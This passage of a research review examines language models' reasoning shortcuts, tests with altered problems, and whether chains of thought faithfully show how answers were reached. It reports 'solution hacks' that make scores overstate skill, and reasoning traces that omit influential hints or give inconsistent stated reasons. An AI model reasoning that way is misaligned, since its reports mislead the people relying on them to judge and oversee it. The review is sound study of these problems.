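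Each equality in the example follows from the rules of arithmetic, so this shortcut is also a step-by-step deduction. Zhuang and colleagues treat its use as a sign of number sense, the ability to notice structure in numbers and choose a method accordingly. But not all of their shortcuts are exact. One is to estimate 248 × 4,012 as 250 × 4,000. Another is to notice that 70 × 16 must end in 0 and pick the only answer option that does, which works if one of the options is correct.

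Zhuang and colleagues don't apply their definition consistently. They counted shortcuts with a model judge, a language model that labels other models' solutions. They told the judge not to count an answer as a shortcut if it relies on precise calculations or works out exact values. Read literally, that instruction rules out their own shortcut for 98 × 34.

### Avoiding what the problem tests

Ren and colleagues compare a solution with the purpose of the problem. For each problem q, they write C(q) for the targeted capability, meaning the skill the problem is designed to measure. M(q) is the set of strategies that experts in the subject accept as ways of using that skill, which can include methods that differ from the reference solution. A solution is a "solution hack" if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces C(q) with a strategy outside M(q) and never gives a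 valid derivation that establishes the answer. They turn this definition into three questions:

1. Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is intended to test? Guessing some incidental value along the way doesn't matter.
2. Does it bypass the targeted capability, as opposed to using that capability in an unexpected way?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer by itself, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

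The same technique can serve different purposes, so Ren and colleagues don't simply ban certain techniques. They illustrate this with two chemistry solutions that both test candidate compounds.

In one example, a model had to identify a metal salt. It used the data to derive an equation linking two unknown masses, M_A = 0.7813 M_M + 12.212, before trying iron, with a mass of 56. It then checked iron against every condition in the problem and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues classify this solution as clean.

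In the second, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it matched, and stopped. It did not calculate the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the model used the 81% only to check a remembered answer.

The model could have reasoned from the 81% thallium content instead. Thallium has an atomic mass of about 204, so the rest of the compound must have a mass of about 204 × 19/81, or 48, per thallium atom. Sulfate fits because it has a mass of 96 and pairs with two thallium atoms, while carbonate would give 30 and nitrate 62.

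The table adapts Ren and colleagues' general guide to the boundary.

| Technique | Hack | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidates | Guess or recall an answer, check that it fits, and leave other candidates open | Test candidates where this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive |
| Using a known formula | Assert the formula at the step where the problem calls for deriving it | Cite an established theorem that the problem allows, and apply it correctly |
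| Looking at cases | Draw a general conclusion from a few cases | Cover every relevant case, or prove the general claim |
| Computing numerically | Search for the answer where the problem calls for an analytical derivation | Check an answer that the solver has already derived |
| Simplifying | Silently drop a condition and solve an easier problem | State and justify an approximation that the problem permits |

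Ren and colleagues distinguish the chemistry solutions by whether the model worked from the data before naming candidates, whether it ruled out rivals, and whether it did the arithmetic needed to settle the answer. Only the last two affect whether the argument is valid, since a solver can guess an answer and then prove it, as with the quadratic equation. Whether the model guessed before or after working from the data is at most a clue to whether it used the skill the problem tests.

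In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, which is about 200,162, looked for primes between 200,130 and 200,200, and multiplied runs of six until one gave N. Ren and colleagues call this a hack on all three questions. But every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so checking that the six numbers are prime and multiply to N proves the answer.

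The third question therefore seems to count in the model's favor. Any case for calling the solution a hack has to rest on the first two, which depend on the purpose of the problem. Ren and colleagues describe the intended solution only as a number-theoretic derivation, so it is hard to judge how much of it the search replaced.

Solution hacks and solutions with mistakes overlap considerably, but the two categories are clearly not the same. In one test, a program that looks for incorrect steps checked 109 hacked and 117 clean solutions, all with correct final answers. It flagged 85.3% of the hacks and 53.0% of the clean solutions.

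The definition applies only to problems that test a derivation. If a question tests whether someone knows a fact, recalling the fact is the right method. Someone therefore has to decide what each problem tests before labeling its solutions.

### Purposeful moves

In *SHAPE of Thinking*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) classify the moves in a chain of thought without asking whether they are shortcuts. They use "heuristic" much as Polya did, to mean a purposeful move that guides problem solving. Their taxonomy, SHAPE, has eleven families and combines Polya's list with three later ones from mathematics education.

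| Code | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| H1 | Changes the form of the problem, for example from words to a diagram |
| H2 | Interprets an object in the problem in a new way |
| H3 | Introduces notation or an auxiliary object, such as an extra line in a figure |
| H4 | Identifies the type of problem, restates the goal or picks out the key conditions |
| H5 | Tries a simpler version of the problem |
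| H6 | Splits the problem into cases or subproblems |
| H7 | Argues by contradiction |
| H8 | Uses an analogy or brings in a theorem |
| H9 | Tries particular numbers, looks for patterns or uses symmetry |
| H10 | Works backward from the goal |
| H11 | Checks the work, generalizes it or changes course |

Four other labels cover text without such a move: repeating the problem (N1), routine computation (N2), unrelated remarks (N3) and stating the final answer (N4).

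Heuristics in this sense can guarantee a correct answer. Arguing by contradiction and splitting a problem into cases that cover every possibility are both standard methods of proof. Song and colleagues don't judge whether a move is valid or whether the chain of thought is faithful.

Like Ren and colleagues, Song and colleagues label a passage by its role, but they consider its role in the solution rather than its relation to what the problem tests. They divide the text into units, each the longest stretch that serves a particular move, and give each unit one or more labels. For example, a line of equations may be labeled H3 if it introduces a new unknown, but N2 if it only carries out a plan the solver has already chosen.

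One of their examples asks for the probability that three different numbers from 1 to 6 can be the sides of a triangle. One model went through all 20 possible triples in turn, which Song and colleagues label routine computation. Another counted the triples that fail, meaning those whose two smaller numbers add up to no more than the largest. When the largest number is 3, 4, 5 or 6, there are 1, 2, 4 and 6 of these respectively, or 13 in all. That leaves 7 of the 20, so the probability is 7/20. Song and colleagues label this explicit case analysis. Both models covered every case, but only the second organized them in a way that reduced the work. (The first also made a mistake. It accepted 2, 3 and 5, and so answered 8/20.)

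### Four solutions under five definitions

The following table compares the definitions on four solutions with correct answers. Three are the multiplication of 98 by 34, the search for six primes and the count of triangles by largest side. The fourth is another of Ren and colleagues' examples, in which a model had to find a formula for a sequence beginning 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. The model guessed that term n is the whole-number part of nφ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. It checked the guess against some terms but did not prove it.

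| Is it a shortcut or heuristic? | 98 × 34 by rounding to 100 and correcting | Six primes by numerical search | Formula from small cases | Triangles by exhaustive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues: fails on different data | No | No, if the primes are always consecutive | Yes | No |
| Dziri and colleagues: matches fragments from training | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data |
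| Zhuang and colleagues: uses numerical structure to save work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ren and colleagues: bypasses the targeted capability | No, unless the problem tests long multiplication | Yes | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues: makes a purposeful move | Yes (H2) | Yes (H9) | Yes (H9) | Yes (H6) |

Zhuang and colleagues classified the multiplication themselves, Ren and colleagues classified the primes and the sequence, and Song and colleagues classified the triangles. The other entries come from applying each definition as worded, and some are debatable. For instance, taking the sixth root saves work in the search for primes because it leaves only 35 odd numbers to test, but Zhuang and colleagues wrote their definition for mental arithmetic and might not apply it to this search.

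The first row treats each solution as a general method. Extending a pattern from small cases happened to work for the sequence, but it doesn't always. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. Six points give at most 31 regions, not the 32 expected from doubling.

Four properties account for most of the disagreement in the table: whether a solution is valid, how much work it takes compared with the standard method, how many other problems its method works on, and whether it uses the skill that the problem tests. The search for primes is valid, quick and reusable, but Ren and colleagues count it as a hack because of what they think the problem tests. The formula for the sequence is correct and just as quick, but the argument for it is invalid.

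The definition also determines whether a high rate of shortcut use is desirable. On Zhuang and colleagues' benchmark, a model that uses shortcuts on suitable problems shows more number sense. In Ren and colleagues' study, a higher rate means that the model's score overstates its skill. The same model could do well by one measure and badly by the other, so it makes little sense to compare the two rates.

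The four properties also require different evidence. An expert can often judge validity from the written solution alone. Judging how much work a solution saved requires a standard method to compare it with, and judging whether its method generalizes requires trying the method on other problems. Whether the solution used the right skill depends on what the problem's author wanted to test, which may not be clear from the problem.

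## Can altered problems reveal a shortcut?

Altered problems can reveal a shortcut if the change makes the shortcut and a correct deduction give different answers. The model's answer is then evidence of which method it used, and researchers don't have to look inside the model or trust its written reasoning. The evidence is much weaker if the altered problem is also harder, or if researchers know only that accuracy fell.

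### Making the shortcut fail

Conflict items such as the bat-and-ball problem apply this logic to people. A well-known early set for language models is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. A common task for models at the time was classifying whether one sentence followed from another. In the usual training data, it often did when the two shared most of their words. HANS contains pairs that share nearly all their words but in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, such as "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that classifies the second as following is probably matching words. HANS also contains pairs in which the second sentence does follow, so a model can't do well by always answering no.

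Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave language models syllogisms like those that reveal belief bias in people, and found that the models also tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe et al., 2026) describes later studies with the same result.

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 points among the weaker ones.

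However, this gap may partly reflect a tendency to answer "invalid". Half of the arguments use made-up words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues grouped these with the arguments that have unbelievable conclusions. Their totals imply that 58 of the 78 conflict items are valid arguments, while 64 of the 82 other items are invalid. A program that always answered "invalid" would score 26% on the conflict items and 78% on the others. This 52-point gap would look like belief bias, even though the program ignored what the conclusions said. A fairer set would have the same proportion of valid arguments in both groups.

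### Old answers to new puzzles

A wrong answer is more informative when it is the one the shortcut would produce. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 well-known logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants, changing the numbers or constraints so that the same kind of reasoning leads to a different answer. One could, for example, take the puzzle about a farmer who has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for only one of them, and let the boat hold all three. One crossing is then enough, so a model that still describes seven has almost certainly recalled the original solution.

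Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested 11 models, the best of which were nearly perfect on the original puzzles and did much worse on the variants. The five small open models each gave between 33 and 74 correct answers, at most half of the total. The researchers attribute most errors to over-elaboration and to what they call phantom recall, in which a model confidently repeats a memorized solution or explanation that no longer fits. Of these two, only phantom recall is evidence of a shortcut. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from these scores.

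### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a social media user asked four leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. All four gave the wrong answer, walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models on the question. On a single attempt, 42 gave the same wrong answer, and only 5 were right in all ten attempts when the question was repeated.

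Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated this mistake in six open models, all of which made it. They measured each model's preference as

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer, so a positive s means that it prefers walking. They then masked or replaced one part of the question at a time and recorded how much s changed. Changing the distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much effect as changing the goal of washing the car.

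Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. A model that took the goal into account would choose driving at every distance, but all six models switched from walking to driving between 800 meters and 3 kilometers, much as they did when the destination was a coffee shop. This is better evidence of a distance rule than any single mistake, because the rule predicts the whole curve. The result applies only to the models' immediate answers, because Li and colleagues calculated s without letting the models write any reasoning first.

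To see how far the problem extends, Li and colleagues wrote 500 questions, most of which set a cue such as a short distance or a low price against an unstated requirement. They asked each of 14 models every question ten times, and counted a question as solved only if all ten answers were right. By this standard, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 74.6% of them, and the worst, Qwen3-32B, solved 49.6%. Individual answers were right 70% to 86% of the time. (The standard is a demanding one. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt would get ten in a row only 60% of the time.)

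The models often seemed to have the knowledge they needed, since they solved 74.5% of the questions that included a small hint, such as emphasis on "my car", but only 59.2% of those without one. They solved 62.8% of questions with strong cues and 59.6% of those with weak cues, which does not fit well with the idea that the cue overpowers the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues think the models more often fail to consider the requirement. When the researchers told three models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering, GPT-5.4's individual answers improved from 81.7% to 88.0% correct and Llama 4 Scout's from 70.3% to 79.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not improve.

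The most important result for measuring shortcuts came from matched questions that removed the requirement. In one, the person wants to pick up a gift card at the car wash, so the car isn't needed and walking is right. Of the 14 models, 12 did worse on the matched questions than on the conflict items, and average accuracy fell from 69.2% to 50.9%. Some of the correct answers to the conflict items must therefore have come from a tendency to choose the more laborious option. With the conflict items alone, researchers would have credited those answers to the models noticing that the car had to be there.

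### Contradicting known facts

A model can also fail a conflict item because it lacks the facts it needs. To rule this out, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models to compare pairs of quantities, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and separately to give each number. If a model gives a greater length for the Nile but picks the Danube as the longer river, its answer contradicts its own figures. Across ten kinds of facts, including city populations and atomic numbers, the models' numbers implied the right answer more often than the models chose it when comparing directly.

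Lehmann and colleagues suspected three cues: which name came first in the question, which was more popular, and which had the stronger association with words like "longest". Such cues are often right, since Mount Everest is famous because it is so tall. They therefore selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, and so that every combination of the three cues and the model's own numbers being right or wrong was equally common. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

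RR = P(correct | cue points to the right answer) / P(correct | cue points to the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. Order mattered most, with a ratio of almost 2 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word associations. The ratio for the models' own numbers rose to about 1.5 in the largest models.

Lehmann and colleagues also sorted individual answers, using a simple statistical model that predicted each choice from the cues alone. They attributed a choice to numerical reasoning if it matched the language model's own numbers but not this prediction, and to the cues if it matched the prediction but not the numbers. When the numbers and the cues gave the same answer, the choice could have come from either. Small models followed the cues more often, and large ones followed their numbers more often, particularly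 when the two numbers were far apart. This makes sense, because even rough knowledge is enough to compare very different quantities.

The models sometimes gave different numbers when the wording changed, so a model might contradict its earlier figures because it recalled different ones during the comparison, not because it used a cue. But if this variation were random, it wouldn't explain why the choices followed order and popularity.

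### Estimating deduction and heuristics separately

The error rate on conflict items understates how often a heuristic is available, because when deduction succeeds, the answer is correct whether or not the heuristic was available. Process dissociation, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991 for memory research, tries to correct for this by adding agreeing items, on which the heuristic and deduction lead to the same answer.

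*Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making* (Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues, 2006) applied the process-dissociation procedure to problems like the one about engineers and lawyers. Its example describes a man named Dan, who sounds somewhat like an engineer. The description conflicts with the proportions if he comes from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and agrees with them if the group has 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

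Suppose deduction succeeds with probability D, and when it fails, the heuristic determines the answer with probability H. On an agreeing item, the solver gives the heuristic's answer if deduction succeeds, or if deduction fails and the heuristic acts. On a conflict item, the solver gives that answer only if deduction fails and the heuristic acts. The rates are therefore

agreeing = D + (1 − D)H

conflict = (1 − D)H

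Subtracting the second from the first gives D, and H follows from the second:

D = agreeing − conflict

H = conflict / (1 − D)

If a solver gives the heuristic's answer on 90% of agreeing items and 30% of conflict items, D is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and H is 0.30/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75. The heuristic causes errors on only 30% of the conflict items, but the solver follows it in three quarters of the cases where deduction fails.

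These estimates assume, among other things, that deduction takes priority whenever it succeeds. If the heuristic takes priority instead, the rate of correct answers is H + (1 − H)D on agreeing items and (1 − H)D on conflict items. The same data, with 90% and 70% correct, then give H = 0.20 and D = 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, which describes a solver that deduces most answers and rarely uses the heuristic.

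Ferreira and colleagues preferred the version with deduction first because it explained the results of their four experiments better. In that version, for instance, telling people to answer rationally raised D but not H, and giving them a second task lowered D but not H. These patterns were weak or absent in the version with the heuristic first. However, both versions fitted the data adequately in three of the four experiments.

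The equations also imply that a solver who uses neither deduction nor the heuristic always gives the opposite of the heuristic's answer. If the solver instead guesses at random between two options, D is still 0.60, but H falls to 0.50, because the 0.75 now includes guesses that happen to match the heuristic's answer (0.50 + 0.50 × ½ = 0.75).

Finally, D and H must be the same on both kinds of item. *The screen inferiority depends on test format in reasoning and meta-reasoning tasks* includes a version of the bat-and-ball problem without the conflict: the two cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1, and the question is how much the ball costs. The tempting answer of 10 cents is now right. But the problem is also easier because it takes one subtraction and no algebra, so D is probably higher. Reversing the proportions of engineers and lawyers gives a better match because the reasoning stays the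 same. Even so, *Invariance Violations* found that the assumption of equal D and H failed for moral judgments, as it had for the models examined in *The invariance assumption in process-dissociation models* (Klauer, Dittrich and colleagues, 2015).

Language models could break these assumptions in ways that people usually don't. A model may have seen the bat-and-ball problem so often in training that it simply recalls "5 cents", and the equations would count this as deduction. It may also mistake an altered puzzle for the original, which would make D lower on the altered version. And a tendency to choose the more laborious option, as in the car-wash study, would just look like a low H. (The published car-wash scores can't go into the equations, because they count a question as wrong if any of the ten answers is wrong.)

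Researchers do not appear to have used process dissociation on language models' deductions yet. It would be easy to try, since it needs only matched items and final answers. A model can also attempt the same item many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers could check how much the rates vary between items, which is hard to do with people.

### When the shortcut is optional

Conflict items can't detect a shortcut that always gives the right answer, such as rounding 98 to 100 and then correcting the product. Zhuang and colleagues instead varied how much work a shortcut saves. Their benchmark, SenseMath, has 4,800 problems, covering eight kinds of shortcut with 50 templates for each kind, four number lengths and three matched variants. The "strong" variant has an effective shortcut, the "weak" variant has one that helps only partly, and the "control" is meant to have none.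 For example, 98 × 34 is a strong variant whose control is 47 × 40.

Five models solved the problems under three instructions. The table shows how often a model judge found that they used a shortcut on strong variants with four-digit numbers.

| Instruction | Solutions using a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Calculate digit by digit, without shortcuts | 9% or less |
| Show step-by-step reasoning | 20–39% |
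| Use intuition, number sense and estimation | 68–86% |

So the models could use shortcuts much more often than they ordinarily did. With 16-digit numbers, the rate of shortcut use under the ordinary step-by-step instruction rose to 37–59%. A model's rate therefore depends on the instruction and the problems, and is hard to interpret without knowing both.

The table may exaggerate the effect of inviting shortcuts. The third instruction also asked for "brief reasoning", and the judge's instructions listed skipped calculation steps as a sign of a shortcut. The judge could therefore have classified a response as a shortcut when the model did the same calculation but wrote less of it down.

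For the control variants, Zhuang and colleagues mainly report changes in accuracy, not rates of shortcut use. When they invited shortcuts, Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed on strong variants but fell by 8 to 10 percentage points on weak and control ones, as one would expect if it tried shortcuts where they didn't work. GPT-4.1-mini improved by 9 points on both strong and control variants, so its gain on the strong ones can't be credited to the intended shortcuts.

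Zhuang and colleagues also asked models whether each problem could be solved much faster with mental math or a clever observation. GPT-4o-mini answered yes for every strong variant and every control, and the other models answered no for at most 21% of the controls. They conclude that models report shortcuts where there are none, but some of the controls do have shortcuts. One can solve 47 × 40 as 50 × 40 − 3 × 40 = 1,880. Another control asks for 33 × 87 and offers the answers 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871, with a note that no option can be eliminated. The product must be less than 33 × 90 = 2,970, which leaves only 2,871. A model that answers yes for either of these controls is right, though two examples don't show how common such controls are.

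### Where in a solution do heuristics appear?

All of these tests treat a solution as a single unit, but a model might use a heuristic for one step and deduce the next. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, looked for heuristic steps by adding distractors, statements that a solver doesn't need. One of their problems asks how many apples Judy has, given that Peggy has 5, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The shortest solution is to work out that Walter has 7 and then that Judy has 9. A solver who picks statements because they share a name with the question may also work out how many Judy's mother has.

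Aoki and colleagues first added distractors to grade-school math problems. GPT-4 used an ordinary distractor in 21.1% of problems, and one that shared a name with the question in 35.5%. For Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 18.4% and 57.9%.

They then built artificial problems that take five steps. They gave each model the correct solution up to a certain point and recorded whether it continued with the right statement or with a distractor that also mentioned the person from the previous step. For each point, they calculated

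r = distractors chosen / (distractors chosen + right statements chosen)

which would be 0.5 if the model chose between the two at random. The models generally chose distractors more often when they were further from the answer, and the trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can plan only a few steps ahead, so they rely on heuristics until the answer is within reach.

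The trend comes from only three of the five steps, because Aoki and colleagues left out the first and last, which have special properties. Choosing a distractor also doesn't make a solution invalid. A solver who works out how many apples everyone has before answering the question takes a longer route, but every step can be correct.

Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) comes closest. It reports that when a reasoning model's first step led to a wrong answer, its final answer was usually wrong too. That fits the idea that early steps are the vulnerable ones, but it doesn't show that heuristics caused the mistakes, because hard problems would also produce both bad first steps and wrong final answers.

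### What a fall in accuracy shows

Two well-known benchmarks test models on altered math problems, but neither specifies in advance which wrong answer a shortcut would give. GSM-Symbolic (2024) generates new versions of grade-school word problems by changing details such as names and numbers. MATH-Perturb (2025) makes small changes to competition problems. Its "simple" changes preserve the solution method, while its "hard" changes require a different one. Researchers have often taken lower scores on such problems as evidence that models match patterns or reuse learned methods.

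But accuracy can also fall because the altered problem is harder. If we change the 40 in x² + 3x − 40 = 0 to 41, a solver who remembers the answer 5 will answer incorrectly. The change also makes the quadratic formula harder to use, because the solver now needs the square root of 173 instead of 169. Someone who applies the formula every time would probably make more mistakes on the new equation.

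Song and colleagues tested the usual interpretation on 115 MATH-Perturb problems, each with an original, a simple and a hard version. They labeled six models' solutions using their eleven families of moves. They then calculated what share of the labels belonged to each family, and compared the shares u for one version with the shares v for another using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ Σ u log₂(u/m) + ½ Σ v log₂(v/m), where m = (u + v)/2

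The sums run over the eleven families. The result is 0 if the two solutions use the same mix of moves and 1 if they have no moves in common.

All six models changed their mix of moves more on the hard versions of the problems than on the simple ones. The mix should have changed little if the models had failed the hard versions because they kept using the old method. Qwen3-8B solved 96% of the original problems, 94% of the simple versions and 84% of the hard ones. Its average divergence from the original solutions was 0.043 for the simple versions and 0.066 for the hard ones. In the first five units of the solutions, the divergence was already higher for the hard versions, at 0.190 compared with 0.160 for the simple ones.

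This is good evidence against inferring an unchanged strategy from a fall in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the models adapted properly. The hard versions call for a different method, so even a model that adapted only partly would show a larger change. The families are also broad, and a model could misuse the same theorem twice while the text around it changed. Song and colleagues accept that models may still reuse particular methods inappropriately. The labels also describe only what the models wrote.

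Wrong answers can also be evidence of a model's strategy. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) compared language models' answers with those of a computer simulation of human reasoning that can be set to deliberate more or less. Larger models' answers looked more like those from the more deliberate settings. This remained true when the researchers compared only the errors, so a model's pattern of answers can become more deliberate even where the answers are still wrong.

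### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

If biased answers come from answering too quickly, giving a model more room to reason should reduce them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models and 12,350 calls. There were 30 decision questions, five for each of six human biases. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Each question had a neutral version and one with the biasing detail, and the models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The score was

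s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1)

where μ_T and μ_C are the mean answers with and without the biasing detail, n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

Reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts. Ignoring direction, shifts were on average 0.031 larger in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning, a difference small enough to be due to chance. No model's shifts reliably shrank as it used more reasoning tokens. Only anchoring clearly shifted answers in the same direction as in people, with a mean score of 0.163. The framing effect, in which people's choices depend on whether a question mentions gains or losses, clearly went in the opposite direction, with a mean score of −0.336.

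The test covered much less reasoning than its settings allowed. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens, but at the highest limit Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model used more than 1,000 even when the limit was zero. The results therefore don't show what much longer reasoning would do. With five questions per bias, the study could also easily have missed a modest improvement.

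Most of these questions also have no answer a model could deduce. Reasoning looks more useful on tasks that have right answers. In Lehmann and colleagues' study, letting Qwen3 models reason first made their comparisons 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate, although the models still sometimes contradicted their own numbers. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information weakens it. Most were biased toward keeping it, and GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from yes to no only 3.5% of the time. But extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. More reasoning may help mainly when a model has a rule or fact to check its first answer against, but nobody has yet tested this by varying the amount of reasoning on matched conflict items.

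## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached?

The written steps sometimes show how a model reached its answer, but readers usually can't tell from the text alone whether they do. A model can settle on its answer before writing the steps, like the solver who recalled 5 and then wrote out the quadratic formula. It can also do useful computation its text doesn't show. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

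*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Changing a step should be able to change the answer. The answer should depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else. The text should include every important cause of the answer, and its steps should be valid by the standards of the subject. The last condition is debatable, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a model could reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately.

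### Hints that the text leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the example questions of multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the position. The shoppers didn't mention it either when they explained their choice of stockings.

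In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models by adding a suggested answer to the prompt. The models usually gave that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Newer counts are higher for the chain of thought but not for the final reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced a model. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 88% of them and the reply in 33%. For GPT-OSS-120B, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 93% for the chain of thought and 0% for the reply. People who see only the reply would miss most of these mentions. However, the first paper's counts relied on keywords, and a model can name a hint without admitting that it had any effect.

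Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can leave out a hint because it is incomplete, not because it misrepresents the process. They gave three small models hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They then sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated

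faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The result is the probability that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, it reached nearly 0.9 for one model at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. With hints hidden in the formatting, extra samples made little difference.

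A user normally sees one sample, so the figure of 0.9 for 16 samples can overstate how often a user would see the hint mentioned. If each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would include at least one mention 89% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument rests on their finding that a chain of thought can transmit part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to describe option C more favorably, and that description might then lead it to choose C. *Thought Branches* (2025) similarly suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. In such cases, the written steps help produce the answer but don't mention the hint that biased them.

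### The same answer to opposite questions

Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. The researchers asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the two reversed. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River.

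Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the original question in 198 of 200 attempts, but also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200. In one reply to the original question, the reason it gave was that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. In one reply to the reversed question, the reason it gave was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these replies might not suspect a problem.

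The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions, and each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, so at least 15 of its 20 answers were the same.
2. Its answers to all questions of that kind, such as which of two books is shorter, leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
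3. The correct answer to the question it got wrong more often went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven such pairs (0.14%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had two (0.04%). Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers for the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76% of the pairs still met the conditions.

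Rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls, in which case its reasoning could be faithful each time. In a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs, the models changed their facts but not their type of argument, for instance by giving the same film different release dates. In a median of 18%, they changed the argument but not the facts, which differences in recall can't explain. But a model judge assigned these categories, and it agreed with human annotators about changed arguments barely more often than expected by chance. The models' consistent lean toward one answer is better evidence that something other than the stated reasons affected the result.

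### Illogical steps to correct answers

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for bad arguments behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam exam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with correct answers. A language model divided each solution into steps and identified the ones the stated argument relied on.

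Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned on, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about a step, including whether the solution used it to reach the answer, whether it contained an obviously invalid deduction, and whether it was later withdrawn or the mistake acknowledged. If all eight answers were consistent with an unacknowledged shortcut, one of the researchers read the solution and decided whether to count it.

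One problem is to find the positive whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that n = 1 works, tried one combination for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 up. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but one failed combination doesn't rule out other combinations or larger values of n. A proof can show that a, b and c would all have to be multiples of 3 when n = 2, and all even when n is larger. Dividing them by 3 or 2 would then give a smaller solution of the same equation, and positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever.

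The table shows how many correct solutions contained a confirmed shortcut of this kind.

| Model | Correct solutions | With a confirmed shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 114 | 5 |
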